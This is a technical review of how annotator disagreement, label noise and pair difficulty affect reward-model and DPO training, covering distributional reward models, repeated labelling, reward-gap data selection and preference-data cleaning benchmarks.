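Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label. When annotators disagreed, the models usually favoured one response about as strongly as when annotators agreed, though ideally they would give the two responses similar scores. For example, a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings had an average reward gap of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.34 on the most contested pairs, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered a tie.

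Majority labels partly explain this, since a 3–2 split and a unanimous choice give the same label. But training on every label did not solve the problem. Another possible reason is that the two responses in a contested pair often differ a lot, for example in length. If the model has learned that people usually like longer answers, a large difference in length produces a large reward gap even when people disagree about which response is better.

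Instance hardness computed from such models would therefore be misleading, because the majority's label would look easy and the minority's would look like an error. Asking another language model to judge the pairs doesn't expose the disagreement either. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed.

To recognise divergence, Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards for each response. In one version, the reward is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so the reward gap between two responses is also normally distributed:

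$$r_1 - r_2 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\; s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1 s_2\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people judging similar responses alike, and training estimates it from the share of ties. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference, and a larger gap to a significant preference. Training then matches the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' labels.

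Suppose the gap has a mean of 0.3. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 60% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 27% of people significantly preferring the first response and 18% the second. A single reward per response can't represent this difference.

A second version predicts how many people would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if both extremes are likely. The table shows how often each model chose the same response as an annotator, and how well it recognised significantly diverging pairs. The second number is the chance that the model ranks a random diverging pair above a random other pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

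| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Recognising divergence, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Recognising divergence, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Normal distribution | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The standard models were slightly worse than guessing at recognising divisive pairs. Using a normal distribution improved recognition without reducing accuracy, but even the best result is modest. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread and a developer flagged the 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs that looked most divisive, about 27% of the flagged pairs would actually be divisive, compared with 15% of a random selection.

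### Different causes, identical labels

Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. Alternatively, suppose that everyone prefers A, but labelling mistakes flip 40% of the labels. If each pair has one label, 60% of the labels favour A in both cases. In a region of similar pairs, kDN therefore has the same expected values in both. Any other hardness score computed from the labels and responses also can't distinguish the two cases, because its input is statistically identical. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based on such labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

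The two cases need different responses, though. If accidents caused the split, the labels for B are mistakes and a developer should correct them. If people really differ, correcting those labels would erase the preferences of the 40% who prefer B.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can reliably estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, however large the dataset is. M-estimators are a broad family of statistical methods that includes maximum likelihood.

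When people label the same pair differently, the disagreement can't come from differences between pairs, as it can when neighbouring pairs have different labels. But the labels still don't show why people disagree. To find out, the developer has to ask the same people again or let them decline to choose. The table adds a third case, in which most people have no preference and guess.

| Cause of the split | Labels for A | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | "No preference" if allowed |
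|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A, 40% random flips | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% guess | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a formula. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people's average choices. Then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

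where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers. In the three cases, $\tau$ is 0.96, 0 and 0.16.

A few repeats are enough to tell the first two cases apart. If 40% of labels are random flips, the chance that five people all repeat their first answer is about 4%. Mixed cases need many more repeats, because estimating $D_{\text{same}}$ to within 10 percentage points takes about 100. However, a developer can average the results over a region, so 100 pairs with one repeat each would be enough.

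Repeated labelling separates lasting differences between annotators from passing ones, but a lasting difference isn't necessarily a difference in values. Annotators may consistently misread the instructions or overlook the same kind of false claim. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

### What repeated labels have revealed

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices marked "slightly better" were especially unstable, so the paper tested its models only on pairs marked "much better".

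Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, by comparison, disagreed on about 37% of pairs in HH-RLHF. If both figures came from the same data, lasting differences between people would account for only about 5 of those 37 percentage points, and people's inconsistency with themselves for the other 32. This is only an illustration, because the tasks differed and the repeat sample was tiny, but it is a reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement reflects settled preferences.

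Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave clearly different ratings to the same prompt and response. They judged that in 57% of these cases the person had no real preference, often because the exchange was a simple greeting. In another 32%, people seemed to form a view on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

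Unlike random flips, this inconsistency changes the typical judgment. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is not yet known whether removing these annotators improves a reward model.

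### Agreement rates from 2022 to 2026

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

In a balanced choice between two options, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. The figures below for HelpSteer, MultiPref and a set of image comparisons use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

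Nvidia's datasets show how much filtering affects the result. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement between ratings rose after reviewers and researchers excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons, kept the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged out to a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used similar filters on over 40,000 samples, including programming tasks and text in 13 languages other than English.

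Annotators for three other collections answered narrower questions. Annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (2026) followed a rubric for legal answers, and those for *Reward Lightning* (2026) scored videos on three aspects. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people judged only which of two images better matched a description.

| Dataset | Year | Agreement |
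|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, researchers with crowdworkers | 2022 | 63% |
| *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness ratings | 2024 | κ = 0.465, then 0.706 after filtering |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 2024 | κ = 0.489, then 0.878 after filtering |
| MultiPref | 2024 | κ = 0.268 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 2025 | κ = 0.890 after filtering |
| *LegalRewardBench* | 2026 | about 80% |
| *Reward Lightning* | 2026 | κ = 0.68 |
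| *Prototypicality Bias* | 2026 | κ = 0.681 on average |

The highest figures are weak evidence of how often people agree, because keeping only the most similar labels creates agreement. If five people each flip a coin between two responses, at least three will always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement by chance. The HelpSteer comparisons have six levels of preference, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The unfiltered figures in the table don't show that people agree more about general conversations than they used to, and the better recent ones come from narrower tasks.

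### When a large difference looks small

A nearly even split suggests that two responses are about equally good, but annotators may simply have missed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates pairs that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In this model, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_2)} = \eta + \alpha\,\Delta$$

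where $\Delta$ is the reward gap that people would perceive on careful reflection, $\alpha$ is how much attention they pay to it, and $\eta$ is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its fluency.

With no such pull ($\eta = 0$), 57% of people choose the better response when the gap is 0.3 and they give it full attention ($\alpha = 1$). The share is also 57% when the gap is 3 and attention is very low ($\alpha = 0.1$), as might happen if one response contains a dangerous error that few annotators notice. More labels would give a better estimate of the 57%, but wouldn't show whether the gap is 0.3 or 3. If the flawed response is also more fluent, so that $\eta$ is −0.5, only 45% choose the better one, and more labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong order.

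Uneven attention can put the wrong response first even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three responses and C the worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C also 60%, and B over C 88%. The last figure is higher because C's flaws are obvious next to B but not next to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model scores B above A, since B's clear win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

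Evidence that this happens in practice is still indirect. Xing found slightly more preference cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling different voters and prompts, as Xing acknowledges. The economics paper *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tests whether hard comparisons or differences between people better explain pooled choices that don't fit a single scale of value. In both cases it examines, differences between people were enough to explain the choices.

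Response times might help to tell hidden differences from small ones. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference. However, an annotator who overlooks a false claim may also answer quickly. The experiment didn't test this, because both bars were in plain view.

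MultiPref could offer a more direct test. If experts agreed on a pair while crowdworkers were evenly split, the two responses would be more likely to have a real difference that crowdworkers missed than to be close in quality.

### When uncertain decisions teach more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider someone who must make a yes-or-no decision without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating a healthy patient and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$.

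If every case is certain, all doctors act alike and their decisions reveal nothing about $c$. If a doctor treats patients at a probability of 20% but not at 10%, then $c$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

$$m \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

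The result depends on strong conditions, including that the observer knows the probability of a heart attack in each case and that the doctor weighs the consequences consistently. The doctor doesn't need to use all the evidence, and under further technical conditions the observer doesn't need to know which evidence the doctor ignored. But a reward model has no record of how likely an annotator thought an answer was to be false, and an annotator who never noticed the claim wasn't knowingly taking a risk.

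The two results are therefore compatible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap when the choice is close to even, if people paid attention. In Xing's model, that information shrinks with the square of $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ a label on an evenly split pair provides only a hundredth as much. A contested region may contain some of the most useful pairs in a dataset or some of the least useful, and the split alone isn't enough to tell which.

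### What to do with a contested region

Dropping contested pairs is the simplest remedy, and it can produce a strong reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* filtered out about 30% of its pairs, and a model trained on the rest together with the original ratings scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. But RewardBench mostly tests pairs with a clear answer. Dropping pairs makes sense for content where people have no real preference, such as greetings. Elsewhere, it leaves less data in a region where the reward model still has to score responses, and it may remove the pairs whose differences are hard to see.

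More labels help when people disagree because of random error. If 40% of labels are flipped, the majority of five people is right 68% of the time and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. When people have different preferences, extra labels only measure the split more precisely. When the difference between two responses is hard to spot, a few judgments from experts with time to check the facts are likely to be more useful than many quick ones.

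A clearer question can address the cause of a disagreement. If annotators disagree about length, the developer can tell them how much detail the user wants. The form of the question can also affect agreement. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that experts judging aesthetics agreed more when they compared two items than when they rated each one. But more agreement is not always better, because a strict rubric can replace the annotators' preferences with its author's.

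Letting people answer "no preference" also has a drawback, because some may declare a tie to avoid a difficult judgment. The number of ties can therefore overstate how often people are indifferent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look more closely at small differences. In the aesthetics study, annotators' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used ties more agreed less with the consensus.

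A distributional reward model represents the disagreement between labellers and can predict it for new responses. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive they were. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a choice between answering and refusing, and eight were underspecified. A developer could handle such prompts separately, for example by training the policy to ask what the user means. But training the reward model requires several labels per pair, and unless the same people label a pair more than once, the labels don't separate lasting differences between people from random error. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides labels from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, which would make the predicted distributions more precise but still wouldn't separate the two.

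## Training on easier pairs, harder pairs or cleaned data

A developer with a hardness score for every preference pair can leave out the hardest pairs, train mostly on them, or flip their labels, all without knowing why they are hard. Researchers have tried all three, and some of their results contradict each other, partly because they measure difficulty in different ways, often with a score from a policy instead of a reward model.

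### The implicit reward gap

Since the best policy under the RLHF objective scales old probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, working backwards from a policy $\pi$ trained with DPO gives the reward it has implicitly learned:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula leaves out a constant for each prompt, which does not affect comparisons. The implicit reward gap of a pair is $\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response 20 times as probable and the rejected response half as probable. The gap is then $0.1 \times \log 40 = 0.37$, which corresponds to a 59% chance of choosing the preferred response.

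The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the implicit reward gap, the same formula as a reward model's loss. If the gap is near zero, training has not taught the policy to favour either response. If it is strongly negative, the policy has learned to favour the response the annotator rejected. An explicit reward gap comes from a separate reward model.

Before DPO starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair's implicit reward gap is zero. The gap can serve as a difficulty score only after a model has been trained, and the choice of model affects which pairs look hard.

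### Leaving out the hardest pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested whether difficulty is stable. They defined a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which the pair's implicit gap stays above 0.4, and measured it for 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across all 40 runs.

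Checking every gap after every training step takes a lot of compute, so they selected pairs using a score that needs less. They split the data randomly in half, trained a policy on each half, and computed each pair's DPO loss under the policy that had not seen it. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. The average loss had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learned step.

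This validation loss is very close to instance hardness. The main difference is that it averages $-\log p$ instead of $1-p$, so one confidently wrong model can raise a pair's score a lot.

Removing the hardest pairs improved all four policies trained this way, on both UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset. The table shows results for two of the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates include a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

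| Training data from UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| All pairs, with labels flipped where a reward model disagreed | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

The policies trained on the easiest half received the pairs in order of difficulty, but shuffling them worked about as well, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

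Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs are too difficult for the model, not mislabelled. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in the smaller dataset, performance did not recover. But if half of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave just as many wrong. The test makes it unlikely that most of the hardest labels are wrong, but many of them could be. Hard pairs also did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in the cleaner dataset.

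Their better evidence comes from training three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on growing shares of the smaller dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for the one with 14 billion. These percentages are approximate because they come from fitting a parabola to scattered results, but wrong labels alone would not explain why a larger model could use more of the hard pairs.

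In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for reward models. Starting from the Bradley–Terry model, they calculate how far the loss on a sample of pairs is likely to be from its expected value, and find that this difference is smaller when reward gaps are large and consistent. Filtering pairs by reward gap improved the calibrated accuracy of reward models trained from three open language models. It also improved the policies optimised against those reward models.

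### Training on the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They computed implicit gaps with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, ranked the pairs, and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. They then trained other models on those pairs.

Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small gaps have the strongest effect on training, because the slope of the loss falls from 0.5 towards zero as the gap grows from zero. But the slope approaches 1 when the gap is strongly negative, and wrong labels are likely to be common among those pairs. Their argument excludes this case by assuming that the data are well aligned, but their ranking uses the signed gap, so it selects the most negative pairs first.

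The table shows how accurate reward models trained from Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, were on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Smallest 10% of gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on a random selection for every dataset, but it beat training on the full data only for SHP. On Skywork, it also caused a large drop in reasoning accuracy that the overall score doesn't show, from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the selected ones. A random 10% of the pairs gave only 63.4%, so having less data probably explains most of the drop.

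DPO training on the selected pairs gave length-controlled win rates about 1 point higher than training on random pairs for each of the four datasets. A difference of this size on one dataset is within the sampling error for 805 prompts, but the consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect.

A further test on SHP suggests that the pairs with the very smallest gaps are poor training data. Training on the 5% with the smallest gaps gave an accuracy of only 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the smallest 10%. A concentration of wrong labels among those pairs would explain the result better than a lack of data, because 5% of SHP is over 19,000 pairs, about three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection in the table.

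### Close pairs and contradicted labels

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested small and negative gaps separately. From each of three datasets, the researchers selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps, 2,000 with gaps near zero, and the 2,000 with the most negative gaps. They computed explicit gaps with a leading public reward model, and implicit gaps with a small policy trained on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. The table shows the win rates of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model after DPO, as judged by GPT-4. TL;DR is a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

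| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest explicit gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative explicit gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
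| Both gaps combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with gaps near zero gave somewhat worse results than training on random pairs in every case, and training on pairs with strongly negative gaps usually gave far worse results. A developer who puts both in one "hard" group mixes pairs that the scoring model rates about equally with pairs whose labels contradict its scores.

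The training loss fell about as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, and stayed higher on the pairs near zero. It did not reflect the difference in quality because consistently reversed labels are about as easy to learn as correct ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, who also put the most negative implicit gaps first but still beat random selection on UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues scored pairs with a model trained on other data, so its negative gaps may reflect different preferences more often than wrong labels. They also trained larger policies and kept 10% of the dataset, while Deng and colleagues kept 2,000 pairs, or about 3%. Neither study varies these choices one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

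The combined score in the table requires support from both kinds of gap. Deng and colleagues convert each gap into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then combine the probabilities as if they were independent:

$$P(\text{label is right}) = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69. Combining them helps because the two gaps were only weakly correlated, and each gap used alone did badly on at least one dataset.

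In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the true rewards, so a pair's difficulty doesn't depend on scoring mistakes. Training on easier pairs, which have larger gaps in true reward, consistently produced better reward models and policies than training on harder ones. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

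*Hard Examples Are All You Need* found the reverse for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a model generates several answers to a prompt and learns from their relative scores. Training on the hardest examples gave gains of up to 47%. But the paper measures difficulty by how the model performs over repeated attempts at a prompt, not by how close two given responses are. A prompt can be hard in this sense even if one of the model's answers is clearly better than another.

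A simple calculation shows why very large gaps may not be ideal either. Suppose the reward is a single weight $w$ times one feature, such as detail, and two responses differ by $z$ in that feature. The statistical information that one label provides about $w$ is $z^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. With $w = 1$, the reward gap equals $z$:

| Reward gap | Chance that the label favours the better response | Information about the weight |
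|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

The most informative pairs for estimating a feature's weight are fairly easy but not obvious. A label on a close pair is the most informative about that pair's own gap, but it reveals little about the weight because the responses hardly differ. When the gap is very large, the label adds little because the choice is so predictable. This calculation assumes correct labels and a single feature.

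### Comparing the target with the model's progress

A large explicit gap identifies a clear preference, while a small implicit gap identifies one that the policy has not yet learned. The two criteria can conflict. If a pair has a large gap of both kinds, selection by large explicit gaps keeps it and selection by small implicit gaps rejects it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine them in a score they call alignment potential:

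$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|$$

With an explicit gap of 3 and an implicit gap of 0.5, the score is 2.5 and the pair is worth training on. If the implicit gap is already 3, the score is zero.

The absolute values protect against errors in the reward model. In one pair that Huang and colleagues examined, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher, while the policy scored the right one 5.5 higher. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average for that score, so the mislabelled pair would be among the first selected for training. Subtracting the absolute gaps gives 0.7, below that score's average of about 1.3.

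Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential (about 24,000 pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts) raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B, compared with training on a random 40%. It also beat selecting pairs by either gap alone.

To score pairs before any DPO training, a response's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, can replace the usual implicit reward. The constant needs tuning because it determines how much weight the gap between the two responses' scores gets.

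The score may be less reliable on human labels. In these experiments a reward model had chosen the labels, so its explicit gap always agreed with them. In HH-RLHF, a reward model might score the response the annotator rejected 6 points higher than the chosen one, while the policy's implicit gap is zero. Taking the absolute value would give this pair a score of 6, marking it as excellent training data even though the reward model strongly disagrees with the label.

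### When a pair helps one model and not another

Alignment potential depends on the model by construction, because the implicit gap changes as the policy learns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, examine this dependence more directly with influence functions, which estimate how training on one example changes the loss on a validation set. Their simplified version is

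$$IF(d) = \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(d)$$

where $\nabla\ell(d)$ is the gradient of pair $d$'s loss and $\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the gradient of the average validation loss. If the two gradients point the same way, a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss.

They computed these values for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models, sorted the pairs into three equal groups, and continued training on each group:

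- With the lowest influence values, the loss on new test pairs rose, and the average implicit gap became negative.
- With the highest values, the average gap kept growing, but the test loss eventually rose. A few pairs gained very large gaps while many others got worse.
- With medium values, the test loss fell steadily and the gap grew.

The pairs with the highest influence were not the best for training, because the validation labels are imperfect too and a pair can have high influence by matching their peculiarities. The truncated influence function therefore keeps only pairs whose influence lies between a lower and an upper limit.

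Computing it takes about ten hours for 5,000 pairs with a one-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with two scores that take about five minutes. One is the implicit gap. The other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. They keep pairs in the middle range of both scores.

The next table shows length-controlled win rates on UltraFeedback prompts against the same model before DPO.

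| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| Alignment potential | 80.0% | 67.8% |
| Middle range of both scores, 64% | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Only the pairs that this rule drops | 64.3% | 54.8% |

As a group, even the dropped pairs improved both models here, since the win rates are above 50%. They were less useful than the other pairs.

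Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. Their rule selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. This supports the claim that a pair's value depends on the model, but it is weaker evidence that a pair can harm a model, because they did not train models with and without the same individual pairs.

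The effect of a fixed filter also varied between models. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.8% to 80.3%, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, though, and on the larger AlpacaEval the same filter made no difference to Qwen3 8B.

### Thirteen ways to clean the data

Data cleaning starts from a different assumption, that some pairs are bad for any model. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods fall into three families:

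- Language model judges: GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
- Reward models: one approach trains eight models on the dataset and flags the smallest average gaps, much as Wang and colleagues did with ten models on HH-RLHF. Another asks six public reward models to vote on each label.
- Heuristics: these select complex or varied prompts, or measure how much a prompt helps a language model to predict the response.

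Several methods have two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained models' responses with a reward model that none of the methods had used. The table shows average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
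|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Smallest reward gaps, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote, when most of the six reward models contradicted the label, gave the highest score on all four datasets. No other method beat the original data on all of them. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the reward model that scored the results may share biases with the six used for cleaning. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each model with one trained on the uncleaned data, and other methods sometimes had the highest share of wins and ties. On HH-RLHF, for example, keeping complex prompts reached 76%, against 71% for the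 majority vote.

Removal gave a higher average score than flipping in 16 of 20 direct comparisons, largely because flipping makes correct labels wrong when they were flagged by mistake. If 60% of 1,000 flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 400 wrong labels, while removal leaves none. Flipping also can't fix a bad prompt. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had flagged, many had prompts such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data.

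Whether cleaning helped depended heavily on the dataset. Of the 13 methods, eight improved the average score on HH-RLHF, six on SafeRLHF, five on HelpSteer2 and only three on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, the score fell steadily from 3.99 when Yeh and Li removed the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps to 3.73 when they removed 40%. Gao and colleagues had greatly improved a Llama 3 8B policy by removing the hardest half of UltraFeedback, but they used a different difficulty score and a different benchmark, which was evidently enough to reverse the apparent effect.

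The majority vote also worked with other models. It improved the average score in 15 of 20 combinations of five base models and four datasets, including every combination with HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer2 it helped only two of the five models, and one of those gains was negligible. Keeping complex prompts helped in only 10 of the 20 combinations.

### A property of the data or of the model?

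Hardness depends on both the data and the model, but some causes carry over between models better than others. A wrong label is wrong for every model, which may be why removing contradicted labels from HH-RLHF helped all five models. Close pairs also stay close whichever model is trained on them. But a small model may miss a subtle error that a larger one can learn to recognise, and a model that has already learned a preference gains little from seeing it again.

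The order of difficulty seems to transfer fairly well between models. Gao and colleagues found a common learning order, and Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between implicit gaps from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues selected pairs from Skywork with three scoring models and got reward models with accuracies between 74.9% and 75.9%. They inferred from this that the scoring models rank pairs similarly, but different pairs could also produce similar accuracies, and they did not report how much the selections overlapped.

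The best cutoff transfers less well between models of different sizes. Suppose a developer maps a dataset with a 3-billion-parameter model and marks everything beyond the easiest 64% as too hard. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that a 14-billion-parameter model could still benefit from training on the pairs between 64% and 81%. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, selecting data with the help of a 3-billion-parameter policy raised the length-controlled win rate over the full data by 6.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

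A developer can therefore use a map from another model to decide which pairs to inspect, but should recompute the scores with the target model before deleting any. Comparing maps from several model families would help to show why pairs are hard. Pairs that are hard for all of them are the best candidates for relabelling, though models can share biases, while pairs that are hard only for small models may be worth keeping. Reusing a map for a different type of model is riskier than reusing it for a different size, because implicit and explicit gaps were only weakly correlated. A map from a policy may therefore not show where a separate reward model is unreliable.

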